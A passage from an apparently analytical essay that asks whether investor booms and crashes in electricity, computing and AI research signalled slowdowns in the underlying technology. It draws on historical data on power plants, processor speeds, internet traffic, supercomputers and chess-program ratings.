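This is good evidence for the funding mechanism behind the slowdown forecast, but the mechanism operated only in Britain. American and German firms kept improving the technology, and British buyers could import the results. Kennedy and Delargy also pointed out that the United States and Germany built successful electrical industries without a bubble. Britain, which went through something like a hype cycle, ended up with the weakest industry of the three.

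### From shafts to motors

Electricity is better known today for another delay, the decades between a working dynamo and higher factory productivity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) looked to electrification to explain why measured productivity can grow slowly while inventions arrive quickly. Much of the detail comes from Warren Devine's earlier history, *From Shafts to Wires* (1983).

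In a steam-powered factory of the 1880s, one large engine turned a line shaft, a long metal rod that ran beneath the ceiling. Belts and pulleys carried the motion to shafts on other floors and then to each machine. The whole system turned whenever the engine ran, even if only a few machines were in use, and friction wasted much of the power. Managers had to place machines where the shafts could reach them, usually in sturdy buildings of several storeys that kept everything close to the engine. A fault in the main shaft could stop the whole factory.

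The first factories to electrify mostly replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. Factories then adopted group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for a group of machines, so one department could run while another stood idle. Later they adopted unit drive, with a motor on every machine. Once the shafts and belts were gone, architects could design lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and use the space overhead for cranes and better lighting.

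Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899, about a quarter in 1909, a little over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison opened his station.

Factory owners had sensible reasons to delay electrification. A steam plant with years of life left was cheap to keep running, and the largest gains required a new building as well as new motors. Growing industries could build new factories designed for electricity, while established ones often added motors to the old layout and got only part of the benefit. Engineers and architects also had to learn how to design for unit drive.

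The delay in factory productivity gains did not require a pause in the technology, and there is no sign of one. According to Gordon, the real price of electricity fell by 7.4% a year from 1899 to 1923, a total drop of more than four-fifths, while output per hour in electric utilities grew by 5.7% a year, almost three times as fast as in the rest of the economy. Hirsh and Sovacool report that Samuel Insull's Chicago utility installed a 5-megawatt steam turbine in 1905 and a 12-megawatt one by 1911. Someone in 1910 who judged electricity by factory productivity would have found it disappointing, even though generation was improving very quickly.

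Later economic historians have disputed how much of the productivity surge electricity explains. Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* (2014), compared the use of electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general boost to productivity as it spread. Gerben Bakker, Nicholas Crafts and Pieter Woltjer re-estimated American productivity growth from 1899 to 1941 in *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (2017). They concluded that the growth came from many sectors and many kinds of innovation rather than from one dominant technology such as electricity.

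These findings are consistent with the sequence of shafts, group drive and unit drive, and with the slow spread of motors. But they weaken the conclusion people usually draw from this history, that a large economy-wide gain arrives once firms have reorganised around a new technology. If the same motors spread through five countries and the gain was not general, American factories in the 1920s may also have benefited from something else. David (1989) warned in a related paper that the analogy between electrical and information technology would have many limitations if taken very literally.

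### A crash followed by wide use

Electricity is probably the best example of a crash followed by widespread use. American electricity consumption grew by 12% a year from 1900 to 1920 and by 7% a year from 1920 to 1973. According to Hirsh and Sovacool, the price American households paid fell from 544 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1892 to 10 cents in 1970, in 2004 dollars, a fall of 5.1% a year.

The price of light fell faster than the price of electricity because lamps also improved. Nordhaus therefore measured the price of light itself, as the cost of 1,000 lumen-hours. Dividing the price of electricity by the efficacy of the lamp gives a rough version of his measure. A lamp of 1892 gave about 3 lumens per watt, so 1,000 lumen-hours took a third of a kilowatt-hour and cost about $1.80. In 1970, ordinary bulbs gave about 12 lumens per watt, and a household paid less than one cent for the same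 amount of light. The price of light fell by about 6.9% a year over the 78 years, with 5.1 percentage points from cheaper electricity and 1.8 from better lamps.

During the trough, some people correctly expected electricity to recover. *Central-Station Electric Lighting*, an early book on the subject, said the surviving British companies were probably worth less than a tenth of the £500,000 that investors had subscribed. But it also said that the era of lighting from central stations had begun and would restore electricity's standing with investors.

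Even a reader who accepted that forecast would have known little about what was coming or when. The forecast concerned lighting, but most of the industry's growth from the mid-1880s came from factories and transport. Motors had still barely entered American factories 17 years after the crash.

Electricity's recovery did not rescue the products that the boom had paid for. Of the 38 companies in Kennedy and Delargy's data, 28 went into liquidation, and 18 of those returned nothing to their shareholders. As a group, investors had recovered 43.5% of their cash by 1914. The companies had spent 40% of the money raised on rights to technologies, and less than a sixth of that went on technologies that were even remotely competitive. Brush's incandescent lamp was a dead end, and so were most of the batteries. Electricity recovered in the sense that the broad category survived while most of the particular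 products in it failed. This is a much weaker claim than saying that a disappointing product will eventually succeed.

### Utility shares after 1929

American utilities in the 1920s were large, profitable and fashionable. Insull and others controlled them through holding companies, which existed mainly to own shares in other companies and often borrowed heavily to do so. The Dow Jones utility average fell by nearly 90% between September 1929 and mid-1932. Middle West Utilities, one of Insull's main holding companies, went into receivership in 1932.

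The capability record is better than for 1882, although the dates still do not line up exactly with the crash.

| Measure | Up to the peak | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the largest generating units | 5 MW in 1905 to 208 MW in 1929: up 15.5% a year | 208 MW in 1929 to 1,000 MW in 1965: up 4.4% a year |
| Coal burned per kilowatt-hour | About 3.2 lb in 1919 to 1.6 lb in 1930: down 6.3% a year | About 1.6 lb in 1930 to 1.3 lb in 1940: down 2.1% a year |
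| Efficacy of ordinary light bulbs | 3.7 lumens per watt in 1900 to 11.8 in 1920: up 5.8% a year, then flat | Flat to 1940 |
| Real price of electricity | 1899 to 1923: down 7.4% a year | 1923 to 1948, which includes the peak: down 6.7% a year |

The unit sizes come from Hirsh and Sovacool, the coal figures from federal statistics, the bulbs from Nordhaus and the prices from Gordon.

A prediction in 1929 that progress in generation would slow would have been right. Generating units grew much more slowly after the peak, and savings in coal fell by about two-thirds. The price series shows almost no change, but its second interval starts six years before the crash and ends long after it, so a slump in the 1930s could easily fail to show up in it.

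It is much less clear that the share boom had anything to do with the flattening of the coal figures. Industrial shares fell by about as much as utility shares, so the crash was not specific to electricity. The Depression reduced demand for power, and utilities with idle generators had no reason to order bigger ones. The coal figures are also an average over all the stations in use, which improves mainly when utilities build new ones, so they could have flattened even if engineers had kept getting better at designing efficient stations. A record of the best station completed each year would help show whether they had, though in a slump that record would also depend on whether anyone was willing to pay for such a station.

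Gordon argued that technology limited the size of generating units after the Second World War. In 1948, 58% of new units were under 50 megawatts. His evidence was that utilities were installing two or more units per plant when one large one would have been cheaper. Yet Insull's company had been using a 208-megawatt machine since 1929, so manufacturers could evidently build very large units by then. Gordon must have meant that they could not build them at a reasonable cost.

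Efficiency grew faster after the war. Gordon's figures rise from 22% in 1947 to about 33% in the late 1950s, or 3.7% a year if the period ends in 1958. Together with the slower growth of the 1930s, this matches the dip and rise that the recovery forecast implies. But the cause was partly military, and nobody could have predicted it from utility share prices in 1932. Metallurgists had developed tougher steel alloys for wartime aircraft and artillery, and power engineers used them to build larger components that could withstand higher temperatures and pressures.

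Ordinary light bulbs, by contrast, stopped giving more light per watt around 1920. The share boom continued for most of a decade after this stall in one of electricity's best-known products. A different design, the fluorescent lamp, went on sale in 1938 and gave roughly three times as much light per watt as an ordinary bulb.

### Why steam plants stopped improving

Average efficiency then levelled off at about a third, for physical reasons that are fairly well understood. A steam plant burns fuel to boil water and uses the steam to turn a turbine. Hotter steam at higher pressure lets it convert more of the heat into motion, but the temperatures and pressures of the cycle limit efficiency to around 46% in current designs, according to McNerney and colleagues. Losses in the boiler, turbine, generator and other parts take away about 30% of that, leaving 32%, very close to the average that American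 plants achieved.

Engineers could raise the limit on efficiency with still hotter steam, and a few stations reached 40% in the 1960s, but this required exotic and expensive steels. According to Gordon, drawing on Richard Hirsh's history of the industry, the typical unit of the 1960s ran 100 degrees hotter than that of the 1950s, which increased corrosion fiftyfold. The most efficient plants broke down so often that managers stopped ordering them.

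Before the war, manufacturers had also built a larger or hotter unit and run it until they found its faults before designing the next. Under pressure from fast-growing demand, they began to plan each step before they had any experience with the last. When efficiency levelled off, they put more effort into building larger units, and by the end of the 1960s this was causing problems too. Units above 600 megawatts were out of action up to five times as much as units of around 100 megawatts. Turbine blades cracked and twisted. Supercritical boilers, which worked at very high pressure, fell from 63% of new installations in 1970–74 to 6% in 1981–82. Environmental rules added to the problems during the 1970s, but the faults had started to appear in equipment from the early 1960s, before those rules could have caused them.

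The ceiling on efficiency was partly economic. McNerney and colleagues noted that average plant efficiency kept rising in Europe and Japan after it had stopped rising in the United States, and interpreted the American level as a balance between the cost of fuel and the cost of a better plant. Physical limits made each further gain expensive, and whether it was worth paying for depended on local prices.

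The last great peak in utility shares came some 30 years before efficiency levelled off, and efficiency roughly doubled in between, so a hype cycle gave no warning of the levelling. Utility managers had high expectations when it came and kept them afterwards. Hirsh cited forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s of continued steady advances in temperature, pressure and size. According to the publisher's description of his book, *Technology and Transformation in the American Electric Utility Industry* (1989), most managers did not recognise how severe the problem was, or did not want to believe it.

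The industry's economic results helped to hide the stall in thermal efficiency. Output per hour in electric utilities grew by 6.8% a year from 1948 to 1963 and still grew by 5.5% a year from 1963 to 1973, before slowing to 1.2%. Customers turned against the utilities in the 1970s, more than a decade after the stall, when fuel costs jumped and the companies could no longer offset the increase with better plants.

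The earlier warnings came from engineering. Comparing the average efficiency of 33% with a ceiling between 40% and 50% showed that another tenfold gain was impossible, but not when progress would stop. Some engineers also worried about size. At a conference in 1955, one study expressed full confidence that metallurgy would allow larger units, and a discussant replied that "size has now outrun progress". Utilities kept ordering larger units for another 15 years.

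## Computers and the dot-com crash

Technology shares collapsed between March 2000 and October 2002. This crash tests the slowdown forecast better than the electrical busts do, because its dates are exact and records of computing power and internet traffic cover the years before, during and after it. Most of these records show no pause during the crash. But growth in the speed of a single processor, which had been very fast since the mid-1980s, began to slow sharply in 2003.

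### The fall in shares and investment

The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, peaked at 5,048.62 on March 10, 2000, and fell 78% to 1,114.11 by October 9, 2002. According to BenefitsPRO's *Nasdaq reaches for dot com peak* (2013), the broader S&P 500 lost 44% over the same period and the Dow Jones industrial average lost 27%. So investors had turned against technology in particular, whereas after 1929 industrial shares fell about as much as shares in electrical utilities. Fortune's *Nasdaq surpasses internet bubble peak to set new record* (2015) reported that the Nasdaq did not close above its 2000 peak until April 2015.

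Venture capital, the money that specialist funds invest in young companies, fell just as steeply. Funds invested $54.9 billion in American companies in 1999 and nearly $105 billion in 2000, according to Fortune's *Decoding venture capital industry spin* (2016). MoneyTree Survey's *Venture Capital Investing Flat in Q4* (2003) reported $41.3 billion for 2001 and $21.2 billion for 2002, the latter about the same as in 1998. PLANSPONSOR reported $18.2 billion for 2003, 83% less than in 2000.

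The Economist, in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, counted 135 failures of large dot-com companies but thought the fibre-optic cables mattered more. Telecoms companies had spent billions on the cables by the time of the crash, and these remained for later traffic to use, as the railway track of the 1840s had.

### Computing power from the boom to the trough

The best-known measure of progress in computing is the number of transistors, or tiny switches, on a chip. According to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, this number rose from 2,300 on the first logic chip in 1971 to 42 million on the Pentium 4, which Intel released in November 2000. It grew 40% a year, doubling about every two years, which is the rate people usually mean by Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore.

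Growth in transistor counts began to slow around this time. By 2018, Intel's chips had only about a fifteenth of the transistors that Moore's law implied. If the whole gap opened after 2000, growth averaged about 22% a year. This fits the forecast of a slowdown better than anything else in the record, but an average over 18 years does not show whether most of the slowdown came in 2001 or in 2015.

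A chip with twice as many transistors may also not do twice as much. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, instead measured how quickly machines completed standard tasks and what that speed cost after inflation. The growth rate g of computing power per dollar was 0.22 from 1975 to 1985, 0.74 from 1985 to 1995 and 0.61 from 1995 to 2006. Each year, a dollar bought 2.1 times as much computing as the year before in the second period and 1.8 times as much in the third. The difference between these two periods was not statistically significant.

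The last period includes the boom, the crash and the first years of recovery, so a pause could be missed in its average. If progress had stopped from March 2000 to October 2002, a rate of about 0.8 in the other years, only slightly higher than in the decade before, would have produced the same average.

In Nordhaus's postwar record, computing power per dollar grew most slowly between 1975 and 1985, when personal computers such as the Apple I and the IBM PC came out. Nordhaus could not establish what caused the slowdown or exactly when it happened.

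Progress in supercomputers can be dated more precisely. Since 1993, the Top500 project has ranked the world's fastest machines twice a year by how quickly they solve a large set of equations. Nordhaus calculated that the speed of the leading machine grew by 87% a year from June 1993 to November 2006. *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers* (Sim, Khan and Vazhkudai, 2020) shows that new machines took first place in November 2000 and June 2002, both while share prices were falling. During the boom, a machine called ASCI Red had held first place for more than three years. Sim and colleagues also found that every leader since 1997 had beaten a projection in which speed doubled every 18 months from 1993.

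The slowest machine on the list improved just as fast. According to eWeek, the speed of the 500th system grew by 90% a year from 1994 to 2008. This is also an average over many years, but together with the new machines that took first place in 2000 and 2002, it makes a long halt in supercomputing progress during the crash very unlikely.

Supercomputers kept improving through the dot-com crash. One likely reason is that governments funded the fastest machines, and their budgets didn't depend on the Nasdaq. The crash therefore shows that capability can keep growing when expectations collapse, but it is weak evidence about what happens when the collapse removes funding for the best machines.

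### Internet traffic and the 100-day claim

During the boom, people often claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or every three months. Doubling every 100 days would multiply traffic by 12.55 each year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko had worked with Kerry Coffman to estimate traffic on American internet backbones, the high-capacity lines that carry data over long distances. His *Bytes and bits* (2002) listed the three-month claim among the most destructive myths of the boom.

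| December | Estimated US backbone traffic, terabytes a month |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 16.3 |
| 1996 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 |

The claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days had been roughly true for two years. Between December 1994 and December 1996, traffic grew 92-fold, doubling about every 112 days. After that, it doubled roughly once a year. If it had kept doubling every 100 days from the end of 1996, it would have reached about 37 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000, more than a thousand times the actual figure.

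CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, explained how the claim survived. The publicly funded NSFNET backbone closed in 1995, and the commercial providers would not release their traffic figures, so there was no more reliable data. Simple arithmetic could still have exposed the error, because doubling every 90 days for six years multiplies traffic by 16 million. CAIDA pointed out that this would be absurd even if 500 million users downloaded at 1.5 megabits per second around the clock, when most people still used slow modems for about an hour a day. It estimated that traffic doubled every 12 to 18 months for the rest of the 1990s, a little slower than Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate.

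Some of the confusion may have come from treating one company's growth as the growth of the whole internet. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, put a historical question about the bubble to NANOG, a mailing list of network engineers. One engineer who had been active in 2000 replied that traffic had not grown by anything close to 12.55 times a year. Another contributor thought that forecasting a single network's growth from its own statistics was different from forecasting the entire internet's growth without solid data.

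The crash hardly shows up in the traffic estimates. At the midpoints of the estimated ranges, traffic grew by a factor of 2.05 a year from the end of 1996 to the end of 1999, and by 2.06 a year from then until the end of 2001. The two rates are this close partly by luck, since the ranges allow any factor from 1.6 to 2.6 for the second period. But even at the low end, traffic grew by 60% a year while the Nasdaq was collapsing.

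Internet traffic growth later slowed. In 2008, Odlyzko estimated it at 50–60% a year and the research firm Nemertes at 50–100%, according to CircleID's *How Fast is Internet Traffic Growing?* (2008). CircleID argued that Odlyzko's figures were too low because they covered only public data, and traffic was increasingly moving to private connections between networks.

Expectations about the internet could collapse without any slowdown in its use. A company that built for twelvefold annual growth and got a doubling would have had far too much capacity and might well have gone bankrupt, even though doubling every year is extremely fast.

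Traffic is a record of adoption, though, and it can grow without better equipment. For example, a company that buys fibre cheaply after a bankruptcy can fill it without laying any more. A record of network capability would track how much data the best line could carry each second, or the cost of sending a given amount. Traffic growth in 2001 therefore supports the recovery forecast's claim about adoption, but it is weak evidence of whether network technology was improving.

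### Why clock speeds levelled off

In their textbook on computer architecture, the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson chart the speed of single processors, as measured by standard test programs. Florida State University's *Concepts Introduced in Chapter 1* reprints the chart and their explanation for each change in the growth rate.

| Period | Growth in speed per year | Time to double | Main explanation |
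|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s to 1986 | 22% | 3.5 years | Better chip technology |
| 1986 to 2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | Better processor designs as well |
| 2003 to 2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | Limits on power, and on how many instructions a processor can carry out at once |
| 2011 to 2015 | Under 12% | Over 6 years | Limits on splitting a program into parts that run at the same time |
| After 2015 | 3.5% | 20 years | The end of Moore's law |

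At the rates in the table, processors became at most nine times as fast between 2003 and 2018. Growth of 52% a year would have made them more than 500 times as fast.

The break in 2003 came from heat. Computer chips work in steps, and the clock speed is the number of steps per second. The power that a transistor uses as it switches on and off is roughly

P = C × V² × F

where C is its capacitance (the electric charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and F is the clock speed. In the 1970s, Robert Dennard of IBM worked out how to shrink transistors without making chips run hotter. Each generation, engineers made every dimension 30% smaller and cut the voltage by the same proportion.

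Under Dennard's scheme, capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7 of their previous values, while the clock can run 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as fast. Power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49 of what it was. The transistor's area also falls to 0.7² = 0.49, so power per square millimetre stays the same. Engineers could therefore fit twice as many transistors into the same space and run them 43% faster without producing more heat.

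The scheme broke down when engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor switches on at a threshold voltage, and if that threshold is too low, current leaks even when the transistor is off. With V fixed, power per transistor no longer falls (0.7 × 1 × 1.43 = 1.0). Since twice as many transistors still fit in the same area, power density doubles with each generation. Even at a constant clock speed, it rises by 43% if all the transistors are switching.

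Horowitz (2014) put the practical power limit at about 100 watts, the most heat that a cheap heatsink and a reasonably quiet fan could remove from an office computer. He noted that power should have become a problem much earlier, but designers had found many ways to save it. By the early 2000s, these savings were no longer enough. Manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds and put several processors, or cores, on each chip instead. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) concluded that power had become the constraint on the growth of single-processor performance.

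### Whether the crash gave any warning

The 100-watt limit would have applied however much investors spent, although the timing of the slowdown is also consistent with a loss of funding. Progress in computing slowed a few years after the Nasdaq's peak in 2000, so someone who saw the peak and predicted a slowdown could have claimed success. Money was also not enough to restore the old growth rate. By the time the Nasdaq passed its old peak in 2015, single-processor speed was growing by less than 12% a year and was about to slow to 3.5%.

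The same prediction would have been wrong about supercomputers and internet traffic for at least the next several years. Share prices did not indicate which measure of computing would slow down, and a forecaster who chose the measure afterwards could have supported almost any conclusion.

Before the crash, engineers gave warnings that were more useful than a share index because they identified the part of the technology that was in trouble. According to KubeDojo's online history *The Multicore Wall*, Kunle Olukotun and colleagues argued in 1996 for putting several processors on one chip. In 1999 the Intel engineer Shekhar Borkar warned that rising clock speeds were pushing power density beyond manageable limits.

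As with the power stations of the 1960s, Intel kept following a familiar route to better performance, in this case raising clock speeds, after some engineers had explained why it would soon end. It launched the Pentium 4 in 2000 with a design meant for very high clock speeds. In May 2004 it cancelled two planned successors, Tejas and Jayhawk.

### Slower processors and faster supercomputers

Whether extra cores make up for slower progress in each one depends on the task. If a share p of a program's running time can be split among n processors, Amdahl's law gives the total speed-up as

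S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

A program that can split 90% of its work among 64 processors runs only about nine times as fast as on one, because the remaining 10% still has to run on a single processor. If it can split 99.9% of its work, it runs 60 times as fast. Software that mostly runs one step after another would have gained speed less than half as fast after 2003 as before, and hardly at all after 2015, while climate modelers could keep buying more processors to speed up their simulations.

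The speed of the leading supercomputer grew more slowly after the mid-2000s, but the slowdown was much smaller than for single processors. The leader ran at 280,600 gigaflops (billions of calculations per second) in November 2006, according to Nordhaus, and at 122 million gigaflops in June 2018 (TOP500, 2018). That is growth of 69% a year, compared with 87% before.

The rest of the list slowed more. Growth in the speed of the 500th system fell from 90% a year to about 55% after 2008, and The Register (2014) quoted the list's compilers saying overall growth was at a historical low. The combined speed of all 500 machines rose by only 23% in the year to November 2014. In *TOP500 Meanderings*, Feldman (2017) found no definitive cause, but suspected slower progress in chips and the cost of electricity. He noted that buyers were keeping their machines much longer than before, and expected slow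 growth to continue until something else came along.

AI brought a different kind of buyer to supercomputing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) covers about 500 machines, many of them owned by companies, and finds that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold each year from 2019 to 2025. The number of chips in each machine and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. AI work consists largely of matrix arithmetic, which chips can do in parallel, so designers could keep improving AI chips quickly while ordinary processors barely got faster.

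It is less clear that this growth was faster than in the past. Pilz and colleagues compared their figure of 2.5-fold a year with an estimate that the Top500 leader had improved only 1.45-fold a year from 1994 to 2023, but the list's own figures for 1993 and 2018 imply about 1.8-fold a year. Their figure is also a trend through machines that ranked in the top ten when they opened. The leading machine alone improved about 1.9-fold a year, as xAI's Colossus in March 2025 was over 50 times as powerful as Summit, the leader in January 2019. That is much the same rate as the leading supercomputer achieved in the years around the dot-com crash.

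Much of the recent growth came from higher spending. The hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers rose 1.9-fold a year after inflation, so performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year. Nordhaus's figures for 1995 to 2006 show a 1.8-fold yearly improvement. The comparison is rough because Nordhaus measured performance with test programs, while Pilz and colleagues used the chips' advertised maximum speeds. Even so, the best available machine improved about as fast as it had around 2000, or faster, while performance per dollar improved more slowly.

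This dependence on spending makes the dot-com crash a less reassuring precedent for AI. In Pilz and colleagues' data, which cover only 10–20% of AI supercomputing power, companies' share rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. A fall in investors' expectations could now reduce funding for the largest machines more easily than when governments paid for them. Chips might continue to improve, but at the recent rate of 1.6-fold a year per chip, this would deliver only about half of the growth in the machines' computing power on a logarithmic scale, and companies would still have to buy the new chips.

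### Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Reed College's *Case of the Day* explains that American productivity growth slowed considerably after 1973 and stayed slow for about two decades, even as computers spread through offices and factories.

Computers were improving at an increasing rate when Solow wrote. Annual growth in single-processor speed had just risen from 22% to 52%, and Nordhaus found a large and statistically significant acceleration in computing power per dollar from 1985. Solow was right about the economic returns to users, but his observation did not measure how fast the technology was improving.

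American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, stayed high through the dot-com crash and slowed again in the mid-2000s. David had argued in 1990 that firms would need time to reorganise around computers, as factory owners had with electric motors. The later rise is consistent with his argument, though the timing alone cannot show that reorganisation caused it. Computers' price-performance had already been improving very quickly for a decade by the mid-1990s, so the rise did not mark the start of their improvement.

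Another, simpler reason returns did not keep up with chip speeds is that firms buy whole computers, and processing power is only part of what they pay for. In Nordhaus's example, a Dell machine from late 2005 cost $809, of which the processor accounted for $218. The rest paid for software, assembly and parts such as the hard drive and case, and he thought these were unlikely to be getting cheaper as quickly. The official price index for personal computers, which tries to adjust for quality, fell by about 25% a year after inflation between 1990 and 2004, while the price of computing power fell by about 44% a year between 1990 and 2002. Even a firm that used its computers well would have gained less than expected from the growth in processing power.

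## The AI winters: funding, reputation and what programs could do

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI research and confidence in it fell sharply. The winters are usually dated 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 1993, and machine translation had its own collapse after 1966. Early AI research relied on a few government sponsors and had almost no products to sell, so if disappointment can slow a technology by driving away funding, it should have done so in these years.

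### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

From the mid-1950s, the US military, the CIA and the National Science Foundation paid for research on translating Russian scientific papers by computer. The goal was to produce English that readers could not distinguish from an American scientist's writing. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM had demonstrated a program that produced clear sentences about coal, crude oil and explosives, but they had built it to handle only a restricted set.

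The sponsors later asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that no machine had translated general scientific text without human help and that none would soon. In reading tests it cited, readers of raw machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Correcting the output helped readers but saved no time. In a separate trial, 23 translators averaged 8.7 words a minute whether they translated from scratch or edited machine output.

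These tests measured how good machine translation was in the mid-1960s, but not how fast it was improving. ALPAC also printed recent output beside the 1954 sentences and observed that the older ones were more readable. Hutchins (1996) objected in *ALPAC* that this compared a small demonstration with general-purpose systems, some of them still experimental, working on text nobody had prepared for them.

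Accounts of the report's effect on funding conflict. Hutchins wrote that it ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, and the translation researcher Winfred Lehmann, in *Machine Translation Resurrected*, also blamed the committee for an abrupt cut. But Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that sponsors had already been losing faith and reducing their spending for four or five years.

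Funding fluctuated in ALPAC's own accounts rather than declining steadily. The Air Force, the largest sponsor, cut its spending from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, raised it to $2.0 million in 1964 and cut it again to $680,000 in 1965. The National Science Foundation's grants totaled about $650,000 in 1961 and $1.5 million in 1964. Total support was still high when the committee began work, although the Air Force had made its second cut before the report came out.

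### The Lighthill report and the 1970s

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any human job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". By the early 1970s, AI researchers could see why progress was so hard, because they had found that many of their central problems were NP-complete or worse, according to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM. No known method for solving NP-complete problems stays fast in every case as the problems get larger.

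Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to review AI research. According to *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, by the AI pioneer McCarthy, the council wanted help deciding on grant applications. Lighthill presented his 1973 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, as the view of a lay person who had spent two months reading and talking to researchers. He supported work on industrial automation and on how the brain works, but not the attempt to unite them in a general science of machine intelligence.

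Communications of the ACM states that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. If so, the cut is weak evidence that AI programs had stopped improving.

American funding tightened for a different reason. Vietnam-era concerns about military influence over universities led Congress in 1973 to bar ARPA, the defence research agency, from funding work without a direct military purpose. ARPA had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford, so the rule could hurt those laboratories whatever their programs could do.

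The wider field kept growing. SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, doubled its membership between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by mid-1978. Its growth rate g was 0.17 before the Lighthill report and 0.21 after it. Membership reflects interest rather than capability, but this growth shows that the winter of the 1970s was mainly a funding problem for a few famous laboratories.

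### The expert-system bust

The boom of the 1980s was in expert systems, whose rules came from interviews with specialists. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions. The best-known example, XCON, began with 480 rules and configured orders for the computer maker DEC. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

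*How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the rush that followed. Start-ups sold software for building expert systems, and two companies from MIT sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, a popular AI programming language. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, and in 1983 DARPA, formerly ARPA, started a Strategic Computing Initiative, promising self-driving military vehicles, among other things.

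This time both corporate customers and the military withdrew. Customers found that systems meant to replace experts needed other experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, and few companies could afford anything similar. The Lisp workstations also had to compete with ordinary processors, whose speed had begun to grow by 52% a year. DARPA abandoned the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its money to high-performance computing.

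The best expert systems could still do what they had done before the bust. They failed commercially because they cost too much to run, which is a problem of adoption. Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, had also started with bold claims, laboratory prototypes and university start-ups, but they became standard in business. An investor could not have told from the excitement around the two technologies which one would last.

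In 1984, when companies were hiring almost anyone with a few months of AI experience, Drew McDermott of Yale worried that expectations for AI were too high. He described a worst case in which, within five years, autonomous vehicles would fail, the start-ups would close and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He considered it unlikely, but much of it happened. His scenario was about funding and reputation, not how fast programs would improve.

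### Chess ratings

Computer chess has one of the longest records of capability in AI. Players' strength is measured in Elo points, which depend on results against other rated players. The expected score of the stronger player is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference in ratings. A lead of 50 points gives an expected score of 57%, and a lead of 250 gives 81%. Elo ratings have an arbitrary zero, so growth is best measured in points per year.

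In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) gathered several sets of ratings and found that chess programs had gained about 50 points a year for four decades. L. Stephen Coles had earlier estimated a gain of 40 points a year since 1960. The best programs were rated at about 2,000 points in 1980, so these two rates imply the following trend.

| Year | Event | Rating at 40 points a year | Rating at 50 points a year |
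|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | ALPAC report | 1,440 | 1,300 |
| 1973 | Lighthill report | 1,720 | 1,650 |
| 1980 | Usual end of the first winter | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1987 | Expert-system bust | 2,280 | 2,350 |
| 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue beats the world champion | 2,680 | 2,850 |

Except for the one for 1980, these figures are calculated from the trend, not measured, but Grace found that progress was smooth on a scale of years from the 1960s until about 2008. If progress had stopped from 1974 to 1980, the best programs would have fallen 240 to 300 points below the trend, which should be easy to see. A Swedish ratings list that covers the second winter shows fairly steady gains of 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. Chess programs therefore improved at about the same rate during the winters as outside them.

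Some of this improvement came from faster computers, which the AI budget did not pay for. A chess program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves, and it needs a computer about six times as fast to search one level deeper in the same time. In experiments from the 1970s, each extra level added about 200 points to programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000. A sixfold gain takes eight years at the rate of growth in computing power that Nordhaus found for 1975 to 1985 (g = 0.22). Hardware would then have added about 25 points a year, or roughly half of the total improvement, which agrees with Grace's estimate.

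The same calculation overestimates the programs' gains in the next decade. Computing power per dollar grew much faster from 1985 to 1995 (g = 0.74), so hardware alone should have added more than 80 points a year, yet the programs gained only about 50. Part of the explanation is that extra search depth helps less above 2,000 points, as the experiments also found. But methods may also have improved more slowly during the second winter, with faster chips making up the difference, and the ratings cannot rule this out.

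Computer chess is also weak evidence about what happens when sponsors leave, because chess programmers had other sources of support. IBM, for example, paid for Deep Blue.

### Logic, language and speech in the second winter

Logic problems give a better idea of progress in methods. A satisfiability solver checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, the classic NP-complete problem. Grace reproduced solving times collected by João Marques-Silva, a researcher in the field. One problem took 40.66 seconds in 1994 and 0.02 seconds in 2001, a speedup of about 2,000 times. Another went from 1,805 seconds to 0.01 seconds.

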